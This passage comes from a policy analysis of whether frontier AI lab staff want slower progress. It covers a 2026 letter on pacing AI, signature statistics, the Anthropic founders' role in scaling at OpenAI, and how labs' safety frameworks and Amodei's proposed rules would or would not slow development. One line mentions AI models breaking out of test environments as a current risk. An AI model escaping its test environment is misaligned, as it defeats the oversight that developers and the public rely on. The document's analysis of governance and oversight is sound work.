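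The signatories' comments show how much their views differ. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down". Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. A third OpenAI employee, who writes as viemccoy, told "accelerationist followers" that they were "not in favor of stopping" and would fight to make sure that any pause ended. Geoff Penington, another colleague, said he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now half wished it were harder. He was commenting on his own work, while most of the others wrote about what governments and companies should arrange between them.

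### Who signed and who did not

The top of the list includes many of the people who direct frontier research. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, signed. So did Anthropic co-founders Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, Meta's Shengjia Zhao, and John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, also signed, and the consultancy SmarterX reports that DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg did too. Ilya Sutskever, who officially directed the scaling of GPT in the years that Ellen criticises, signed as head of his company, Safe Superintelligence.

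Of the four companies' leaders, Mowshowitz and the letter's organisers listed only Amodei among the prominent names. Mowshowitz also noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing. Its staff may have disagreed, feared their employer's reaction, or not heard about the letter in time.

Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement had pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, saying AI progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it. The company also said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

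### Signature shares

On the evening of the launch, the AI researcher Andrew Trask searched the list of signatories for each company's name and divided the results by the number of employees shown on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz reproduced his figures:

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
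| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

The table shows that one in ten Anthropic employees signed the letter, but people who did not sign did not necessarily oppose pacing. Some had not seen the letter on its first day, some avoid public statements about their employer, and some may have found the text too weak. The totals also kept rising, so the shares cannot be an upper limit on support. Allowing for errors in the headcounts, they are a lower limit on agreement with the text, but not on support for slower AI, since Ball and viemccoy signed without asking for that.

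The denominators are also a problem. LinkedIn's totals include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters as well as researchers. If a fifth of the people listed at OpenAI do technical AI research, and all 350 signatories came from that group, the share among researchers would be about 17 per cent instead of 3.3. The Google row is even harder to interpret. Google employs far more than 10,219 people, so this headcount seems to cover only DeepMind or some other part of the company, while several signatories listed their employer simply as Google.

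The differences in signatures between companies do not show that Anthropic's staff are three times as keen on pacing as OpenAI's. Anthropic's chief executive and several founders had signed, which probably made other staff there more comfortable signing. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and a few well-connected organisers can change a company's total considerably. A random sample of 300 employees, with a good response rate, would be better evidence of opinion at a lab than all these signatures.

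The senior signatories deserve more weight than their number suggests, because Ellen's claim and its extension to other labs concern leading researchers, who are a small group. The list includes the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so it covers a good part of that group. These people see their companies' unpublished results and influence how many researchers and how much computing power go to capabilities. Their signatures show that by mid-2026 many leading researchers wanted the ability to slow the field down. That is hard to reconcile with wanting the greatest possible speed, but it is compatible with favouring moderate acceleration.

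The signatories also gave up little by signing, because the letter doesn't commit them to do anything and leaves the work to the US government. Schulman seems to have noticed this gap, because he added that he would like labs to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government gets involved. A commenter on Mowshowitz's post similarly argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return as chief executive, whereas this one was aimed at government policy.

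Pachocki went further in September and judged the present pace, which the letter had avoided doing. In a blog post quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The phrase "for much longer" still allows some more time at full speed, and he did not say how much.

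### Did the letter understate the danger?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligence to end in disaster unless developers stop, reviewed the letter clause by clause. Mowshowitz reprinted the criticism with his own replies. Soares objected most to the opening, where the signatories wrote that AI could bring a much better future but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares said experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is between 2 and 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would accept a statement that it could greatly improve commutes.

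He also found some phrases ambiguous. "Emerging risks" could mean the current problem of models breaking out of test environments, or machines replacing humanity, and he suspected that many signatories meant the second while readers would understand the first. He doubted that security measures and oversight could contain AI systems that were improving themselves. He would have written that society may need the option to *stop* before automated research accelerates out of control. He was still glad that the letter existed, and praised its openness about automated research.

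Mowshowitz preferred Soares's version of that sentence, but defended the published one because he thought the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He gave no evidence for this. If he is right, many signatories would accept slower progress as an option but not a halt, which would put them close to Amodei's position and far from Soares's. If Soares is right about what they privately believe, some of them are more frightened than the letter shows. Both may be true, since a person can be very frightened and still oppose a halt. We can't tell from the letter alone how many signatories were in that position.

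### The speed that Anthropic's staff expect

Less than two weeks after the letter appeared, Anthropic polled its staff about the future of AI and commissioned a similar survey of the US public. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared the results. Ninety-one per cent of the staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of US adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

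The two groups differed much less about AI's current abilities and its consequences. They had similar views of what AI can already do, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a detailed Korean summary of the work. In both groups, people who expected AI to take over more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

Anthropic's internal poll drew 1,334 responses from all departments, which were not weighted. The pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults from a voluntary online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. The public could answer "don't know", and 12 to 21 per cent did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. Staff could skip a question but had no "don't know" option. These differences make the exact gap between staff and the public uncertain, but they are unlikely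 to explain a gap of 52 percentage points. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, so the gap may not come from what staff see at work.

These expectations don't measure how fast staff want AI to advance, since someone who predicts an early date for a Nobel-level discovery may welcome it or dread it. But they help to interpret requests for a slowdown. When the researchers fed each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median implied economic growth in 2030 was 5.4 per cent for US adults and 17.1 per cent for staff. An employee at the staff median who wanted half the growth they expected would still want about 8.5 per cent, well above the median for US adults. Growth is only a rough proxy for AI capabilities, and the figures depend on the model. They support part of Mowshowitz's earlier suggestion that people who sign such letters may want AI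 to move faster than the public imagines, but they cover only one company and don't separate signatories from non-signatories.

### The question nobody seems to have asked

No lab or outside pollster appears to have published a survey that asks frontier lab staff directly what pace of progress they want. Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers about how they use Claude, and they reported using it in 60 per cent of their work and being 50 per cent more productive as a result. These answers show how AI speeds up AI research, but not whether staff welcome the faster pace.

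Anthropic could find out quickly, since it collected its 1,334 answers in four days. The most useful survey would ask lab staff the 2023 question twice, first assuming that all projects change speed together and then assuming that only their own company does. Researchers who chose "slower" the first time and "current speed" or "faster" the second would be those who stay in the race because of competition rather than their own preference. Anonymity would also give staff less reason to say what their employer or the public would like to hear.

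## What Anthropic's founders did at OpenAI and in Anthropic's first years

While Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI, nobody polled them on how fast AI should advance. The best evidence for those years is OpenAI's announcements at the time and the founders' papers, some of which list each author's contributions. The table lists what the founders and their colleagues built at each step, what they published and what they held back.

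| Date | What they built | What they published | What they held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | A way to train AI on people's choices | The method and its equations | Nothing they announced |
| February to November 2019 | GPT-2 | A paper and a small model, then larger ones | The largest model, for nine months |
| January 2020 | Formulas for the gains from larger models | The formulas and their constants | Nothing they announced |
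| May to September 2020 | GPT-3 | Its design, training settings and computing budget | The model itself, which OpenAI rented out |
| 2022 to early 2023 | The first Claude | Access for selected researchers | General access |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 | Test results and paid access | The model itself |

### Human feedback, 2017

The human-feedback method came from two rival companies. Of the six people who wrote the paper, Christiano and Amodei worked at OpenAI, while Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg worked at DeepMind. The sixth, Tom Brown, later co-founded Anthropic.

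In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) paid contractors to compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips. A model predicted the contractors' preferences by giving each clip a score. If clip A scored one point higher than clip B, the predicted chance that a person would choose A was e/(1 + e), or about 73 per cent. About an hour of comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

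As Ellen says, the paper's opening emphasises getting systems to do useful tasks cheaply. But in the same introduction the researchers mention concerns about "misalignment between our values and the objectives of our RL systems", and cite a paper Amodei had co-written on the subject the year before. They had both aims from the start. They also published the equations and training settings, so any competent lab could copy the method for either purpose.

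### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, which was more than ten times as many as its predecessor. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) has seven authors, including Radford, Sutskever, Clark, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who also co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI released a technical paper and a much smaller model, but withheld the full model, its training code and its data.

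They worried that people might use GPT-2 to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam. They did not say they wanted to slow other labs down, and they predicted that such models would improve further with more data and computing power, which was useful information for competitors. They also wrote that nobody could control this kind of research "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole", so they apparently saw a slowdown as something to avoid.

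OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that the delay gave researchers time to study the risks and the public time to become more sceptical of what they read. Clark and Amanda Askell, who later joined Anthropic, were the paper's third and fourth authors in a list ordered by contribution.

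Some organisations followed OpenAI's cautious approach to releasing GPT-2. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released a similar model in steps, and the company Hugging Face decided not to release some of its own models. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 but chose not to publish his version after talking to other researchers, while a group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that this was possible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the largest version could no longer stop a determined person from building one. By November other labs had released larger models, and OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* presented the rest of the release schedule as a test case for future developers. The episode is some evidence for Amodei's later hope of a race to the top, since a few labs adopted OpenAI's caution. It also shows that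 a developer gains little time by withholding a model after publishing how it works.

### What competitors could learn from the scaling laws

The paper on scaling laws followed in January 2020. Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish led the research, Brown helped write the software, and Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". All four later co-founded Anthropic. The authors thanked Christiano, Clark and Chris Olah, among others, for discussions and comments on drafts.

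Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured a model's loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next piece of text better. With C for computing power, the curve they found is roughly

loss ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power therefore cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. This trend continued over many orders of magnitude and showed no sign of flattening at the upper end, so a company could use cheap small runs to estimate the gain from a much larger one.

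A competitor could also learn that the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 wide layers came within 3 per cent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers, so there was little need to find a better arrangement of layers before spending money on a larger model.

In the paper, Kaplan and colleagues also advised that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and train it on only about twice as much text. Researchers usually trained smaller models until the models nearly stopped improving. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that training a larger model and stopping earlier would reach the same loss with 65 per cent less computing power. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) credits this advice with leading to large models such as GPT-3.

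Lower loss does not guarantee more useful abilities, and the paper said that researchers still needed to examine the link. The authors expected the trend to break down at about three times the computing power that OpenAI would use for GPT-3, though they thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. They also cited earlier work on similar curves and noted that another group had published similar predictions since they finished, so people could have learned outside OpenAI that scale would help.

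Still, OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 because strangers might misuse it, and less than a year later it published formulas that helped other companies build stronger models. Ellen asks why anyone who wanted gradual progress would draw competitors' attention to scaling, and his criticism is fair. AI researchers normally published their work, which may explain the decision, but people who had just delayed GPT-2 knew they could do otherwise.

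### GPT-3

In May 2020, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, introduced GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as GPT-2. Their statement of contributions is unusually specific:

- Dario Amodei "designed and led the research", and also helped to build the models and run the training experiments.
- Tom Brown and Benjamin Mann built much of the system for training at that size and ran experiments with Amodei.
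- Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant language model would keep improving, and used the scaling laws to choose the amounts of data and the model size.
- Clark led the analysis of ethical and social effects.
- Sutskever had argued early for scaling and advised several of the researchers, while Radford had first shown that language models can learn a task from a few examples.

Ellen may concede too much about Sutskever's role in the scaling effort in the case of GPT-3. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, credits Amodei with leading the research and Sutskever with advocacy and advice.

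Brown and colleagues described how they filtered web pages and published the number and width of the layers, the learning rates, and the training computation for eight sizes of model. The largest took 3.14 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. They also reported that people had difficulty telling GPT-3's news articles from those written by humans. Writing convincing news articles was one of the uses that had worried OpenAI when it withheld GPT-2.

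Ellen writes that no other company was prepared to train this type of model on text at such a scale. He is right about the jump to GPT-3, which was about ten times larger than any comparable model before it. But he exaggerates how far behind others were. Between GPT-2 and GPT-3, other groups built models with 8, 11 and 17 billion parameters. The GPT-3 team calculated that training Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 took about a tenth as much computing power as training GPT-3 and processed more than three times as much text.

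The most direct evidence that Amodei wanted to go fast comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*. In her account, he argued after GPT-2 that OpenAI should scale its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 chips to OpenAI, and he wanted to use all of them at once for GPT-3 to lengthen its lead. Some colleagues preferred to scale up in smaller steps. If Hao is right, Amodei hoped to use OpenAI's lead to make the models safe.

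### The commercial interface and the departure

OpenAI (2020) started offering access to GPT-3 on 11 June through an API, which lets other companies' software send text to the model and receive its output. OpenAI approved each customer and could cut off anyone who misused the model, which it could not have done if it had released the model for download. It also wanted revenue to pay for its research. Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder, none of whom helped found Anthropic, wrote the announcement. Ellen, again relying on Hao, says that Amodei had not intended such a quick commercial release and felt that Altman had misled him.

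Ellen gets two details of this period wrong. He dates the GPT-3 paper to December 2020, seven months late, and says OpenAI turned the model into a product through Microsoft. OpenAI offered its own API first and licensed the model to Microsoft only in September (OpenAI, 2020). Neither mistake weakens his argument much. The correct order makes research and product look more closely linked, because OpenAI announced the API only two weeks after the paper appeared.

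On 29 December, OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving and credited him with helping to build GPT-2 and GPT-3 and setting the research direction alongside Sutskever. According to OpenAI's summary of what the group had told it, he and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". The word "probably" left them room to change their minds, but the announcement does show that the founders expected this focus before they had investors or customers.

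Brown, Mann, McCandlish, Daniela Amodei and Askell left around the same time. The first investors in the new company included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who gives much of his money to AI safety. Ellen corrected his text after Tallinn pointed out that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was not in the first round but bought $500 million of non-voting shares later.

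Tallinn also disputed the idea that Anthropic would have struggled without investors who cared about safety. He thinks well-known AI founders can easily raise money, so without those investors Anthropic would have taken venture capital from the start. As he understood it, the founders did not want investors' desire for profit to influence their early strategy. He acknowledged that his name may have helped them recruit. Tallinn knows about the funding first-hand, but he also has his own decision to defend. The computer scientist Wei Dai declined to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans.

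### Holding back the first Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but did not sell it. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* explained in March 2023 that the company aimed "to be thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities" and had decided to use Claude for safety research first. It had since begun to release the model because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI* mentions that the company gave selected outside safety researchers access from 2022.

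Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot in mid-2022 is the strongest evidence that the founders were willing to give up something to avoid a race. An earlier release could have won Anthropic the attention and customers that ChatGPT won that winter. Anthropic held back only the release, though, and continued to develop the model and use it for research.

In *Core Views*, Anthropic also wrote that it "might prefer" AI progress slow enough to spread the transition over centuries, but that it had to prepare for the much faster change it expected. This is a weak statement of preference, and the company did not propose a way to bring about the slower transition. Still, people who wanted faster progress for its own sake would have had little reason to write it.

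Some readers doubted that the release fitted the policy. In a discussion titled *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, one commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front on capabilities, to keep its research relevant, but "not at the actual front of the pack". The commenter thought Claude was still better than the best public system when Anthropic released it. Anthropic's own explanation does not settle whether it was, because Claude's lead could have shrunk without disappearing.

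### The 2023 pitch to investors

A month later, TechCrunch reported on Anthropic's pitch for a new funding round. The company planned a model ten times as capable as the strongest AI then available. Training it would take about 10²⁵ operations, roughly 30 times as many as GPT-3 took. Anthropic told investors that such models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

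The pitch and *Core Views* are consistent on whether Anthropic should build frontier models, but they conflict on what the models were for. *Core Views* treats being near the frontier as a requirement for research, whereas the pitch presents the lead as something to win and perhaps keep. Companies exaggerate when they ask for money, but Anthropic did raise the money and did build larger models. Ellen and others in the AI safety community were also angry to have learned of these plans from a journalist.

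### The disputed promise about the frontier

The argument sharpened in March 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3 and presented Opus, the largest version, as better than its rivals. Ellen accepts that none of the company's earlier releases went far beyond the best systems available. But Anthropic itself said Opus had moved the frontier, which several people thought the company had promised not to do.

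Moskovitz was one of them. According to a writer who saw his comment before it disappeared from the web, he believed that Anthropic had an explicit policy of not advancing the frontier. After the release, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen described a long conversation with Amodei in late October 2022. He had understood from it that Anthropic would build models at or beyond the frontier for research, but would give the public access only to its second-best ones and wait for another company to move first. A later critic of Anthropic reported that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had understood the same thing. The critic also said that prospective employees heard this from Anthropic's leaders, but named none of them.

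Several staff remember it differently, and told the writer who had seen Moskovitz's comment that it "was never an explicit commitment", though it may have described the company's priorities for a time. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in March 2024 that the company had once relied on careful thought about when to release models. He said it had since replaced this approach with a written safety policy and would now build and release whatever the policy allowed.

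Together, these accounts make it very probable that Amodei told people in 2022 that Anthropic would avoid releasing the most capable model. Branwen's version fits the way Anthropic handled the first Claude and the employee's remark about the front of the pack, and Hubinger's explanation implies that there was an earlier approach to replace. The evidence that Amodei *promised* to keep doing so is much weaker. None of the accounts quotes a written commitment, and a listener who hopes for one can easily mistake a description of current plans for a promise.

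That doesn't fully excuse Anthropic. Investors and recruits had relied on their understanding of the policy, and the company could have told them plainly that the policy had changed. Either Amodei knew that Moskovitz had mistaken a plan for a promise, in which case his silence was misleading, or he didn't know and was careless about an important point with one of his first backers.

People also disagreed about whether the release mattered. One defender called it advertising and argued that a small lead on selected tests, a year after GPT-4, would hardly speed up the race. Critics answered that early users found Opus noticeably better than GPT-4, and that rivals respond to apparent leads as well as real ones.

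### How far to trust the accounts

The contribution lists in the papers are the most reliable evidence of who did what at OpenAI, because dozens of colleagues put their names to them while the work was recent. The dated announcements are nearly as reliable for the order of events, but they are weaker evidence of motive because companies write them for the public.

Hao's book is most useful as a source for what people said in private, especially Amodei's argument that OpenAI should scale quickly and release slowly. Ellen describes the book as fact-checked. The Anthropic employee who called Hao unreliable did not say which passages about GPT-3 were wrong, so the denial is a reason to read the book cautiously but does not refute it. The papers independently confirm Amodei's leading role, but the claim that he wanted to scale "as fast as possible" still depends on Hao's account.

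The stories about the 2022 promise come from people recalling conversations after they had become disappointed, and Moskovitz's and Singh's versions are second-hand. Emails from the time or testimony under oath would be better evidence than these recollections. Such material can become public through lawsuits such as Musk's against OpenAI.

### Intent and action

Ellen is largely right about what the founders did. People who later founded Anthropic led the research on scaling and the work on GPT-3, and they published much of what a competitor needed to follow them. At Anthropic they held one model back, then raised money to compete for the lead. Within two years of training the first Claude, they were selling a model they described as the best available.

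The founders' intentions are harder to establish. They tried to slow the release of GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude in 2022, and Amodei reportedly wanted to slow the release of GPT-3 too. If Hao's account is accurate, Amodei also wanted OpenAI to build models faster. None of this shows that he wanted every lab to speed up. The simplest explanation is that he wanted the organisation he worked for to be ahead, so that people he trusted would decide how to use the technology.

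The scaling laws paper does not fit that explanation well, because people who want to keep a lead have good reason not to publish their methods. Perhaps the authors valued open science more than the lead, or assumed that others would soon find the same results. How much their work sped up the field depends largely on whether others would in fact have found those results soon.

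## When the companies say they would slow down, and what they have done

Anthropic replaced its informal caution about releases with a written policy in September 2023. OpenAI published one that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. These frontier safety policies list the dangerous capabilities that a company tests for and the safeguards it should have once a model shows those capabilities. They are also the closest the companies have come to promising to slow down, because a company whose safeguards aren't ready has to wait. The strength of that commitment depends on what the company is allowed to do when a rival doesn't wait.

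### What would make each company stop

OpenAI made a more dramatic promise in its 2018 Charter. It worried that the last stretch before AGI could become a race without time for adequate precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI would decide whether a rival was value-aligned. In January 2026 Amodei forecast powerful AI in one to two years, which arguably meets the time condition, but OpenAI has shown no sign that it will stop competing with Anthropic.

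Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a model with a "High" capability, one that could make existing routes to severe harm easier. For a "Critical" capability, one that could open up entirely new routes, it must also have safeguards during development. Fully automated AI research is one example, and OpenAI wrote that it would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and check that it added little to the overall risk. It also promised to stay more protective than the rival.

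Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has become less explicit about pausing development. In the first version, DeepMind said it might pause development if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready. The 2025 versions focus on release, which a governance body must approve. In September 2025, DeepMind extended these reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the industry, and in February 2025 it wrote that its own adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols".

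| Policy | What makes the company slow down | What it then does | What a rival's behaviour changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | A trustworthy rival nears AGI first | Stops competing and helps the rival | The rival's success triggers the promise |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2025 | Capabilities outrun safeguards | Pauses training or release | From October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival lacked them |
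| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, 2026 | Anthropic can automate AI research and has a clear lead, or all its close rivals are safe | Delays until it can show that its own models are safe enough | Losing the lead, or having one careless rival, removes the duty |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | A model reaches High or Critical capability | Withholds release, or halts development | OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements |
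| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | A model reaches a critical capability level | Withholds release until a governance body approves | Adoption "may depend" on other developers |

The Charter is the only one of these policies under which a rival's success slows the company down, while the others can free a company from some of its duties if a rival is careless. These exceptions could also trigger one another, because a company that relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival gives the next company a reason to do the same. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the rival limits this, but still allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards part of the way to the rival's level.

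### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic's policy was originally the strictest about stopping. It grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stronger protection for more dangerous models. Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outran its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models" capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

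Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as the policy's most significant update yet. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its recommendations for the industry are much more demanding. For instance, developers of AI able to automate research should protect their models even against malicious employees, including the chief executive. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

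Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so one company's pause may not reduce it. If a careful developer stopped while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

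This reasoning does not fit easily with the race to the top. Amodei hopes that a careful company will lead its rivals to take more care, whereas Anthropic argued for version 3 on the assumption that they would overtake it. Both may be true of different practices. Rivals may copy a safeguard that costs little and helps them recruit, but a long pause is expensive, and one company's example alone may not persuade any of them to follow. If so, the race to the top works least well for long pauses, which affect speed the most.

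Version 3.4 still contains two promises to delay. They apply once Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the company's threshold for automating AI research.

- If there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, Anthropic will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
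- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic has a model that can automate research, and two rivals are each two months behind, one of them with weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no clear lead and can't show that all its competitors are safe, so it has no duty to delay. The race is also most dangerous in this situation, which may well be the actual one. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

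Since April 2026, the policy has included a statement that Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The company can therefore still stop for its own reasons, but it has given up the obligation to do so.

### Was it a broken commitment?

The critics' strongest evidence is what Anthropic's own staff told people. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by an Anthropic employee, recalls more than a dozen conversations in which employees told him that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Odysseus was bound to keep him from steering towards the Sirens. He says that when he asked about the disputed promise not to advance the frontier, they contrasted that vague promise with the written policy and told him to hold Anthropic to the policy. Anthropic gave up this formal commitment, which staff had presented as the reliable one, two years after people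 first complained that it had abandoned an informal understanding.

The employee who wrote the post, in a personal capacity, answered this kind of complaint in advance, arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. This is correct. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its commitments in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state pushing ahead recklessly, and in October 2024 the company added the broader exception for cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. But the employee conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

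The exception is a weaker defence than it appears, because Anthropic removed the commitment when it only expected to need the exception. The company had reserved the right to relax its safeguards once a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without protection. When it explained version 3, it said that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen", though it seemed likely enough to prepare for.

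Anthropic did not violate the text of its policy, since it followed its own procedure for changing it, published the change and explained it. But critics are right that it broke the commitment in the sense that people who had joined, funded or defended the company because of it lost what they had relied on, before the commitment had ever required a long pause. Admitting in advance that a promise won't hold has some value, because outsiders can then plan for it. Still, an obligation that a company cancels when it may soon become burdensome could never have slowed the company much.

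Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, worries that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, other companies may see no reason to make one. *The Wall Street Journal* summarised the change as Anthropic dialling back its commitments under competitive pressure, which he considers an oversimplification but not wrong.

The new policy has stronger disclosure rules, which make it easier to see why Anthropic is continuing development but don't require it to stop. The company must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If it relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some board members, must approve the report.

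### Amodei's plan, and which parts bind anyone

Amodei's essays of September and November can be read as an attempt to provide a way to make everyone slow down together, which version 3 lacks. In September he explained the three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's, who would check that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that it can be verified. Amodei did not insist on this order, but the evaluators matter to every step because without them nobody could tell whether a company was keeping to a limit.

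On 30 November he added five principles for a US law. Parekh (2026), who writes the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin to train a frontier model or to use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models. The government could block releases, and also training and internal use, through a defined procedure.
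3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit.** A significantly more capable model would have to wait before anyone could use it to improve its successors. Amodei suggested perhaps 60 to 90 days, as Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports.
5. **Pacing.** The government would block models that reach certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in the words that Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes.

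The power to block training and internal use matters because a lab can speed up its research with a model it never sells, and a law that covered only releases would not prevent that. The waiting period also addresses this use of models to speed up research. Researchers could still use the new model for safety work during the wait, at least under Anthropic's version of the rule.

| Proposal | Does it bind anyone now? |
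|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | No law requires them. Anthropic has admitted some and OpenAI has promised to |
| Coordination among democracies | No agreement limits the rate of progress |
| Global coordination | The US and China have a channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on speed |
| Risk assessment and incident reports | Partly, in California and the European Union |
| Government tests with power to block | No general law in the US, though officials used export controls against two Anthropic models in June |
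| Wait of 60 to 90 days | No. Anthropic has set itself 14 days |
| Capability thresholds | No |

The main exception is California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act also requires the makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but neither law sets how fast companies may develop AI. SB 53 doesn't make Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy legally binding, because Anthropic deals with the legal requirements in separate documents.

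A federal law would be hard to enact. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but Steven Cohen, a public affairs professor at Columbia University, told *Newsweek* that the Trump administration would veto any regulation. Another academic, Shobita Parthasarathy, thought Republicans might now cooperate on AI safety. Stanton (2026) reports both views in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

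### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

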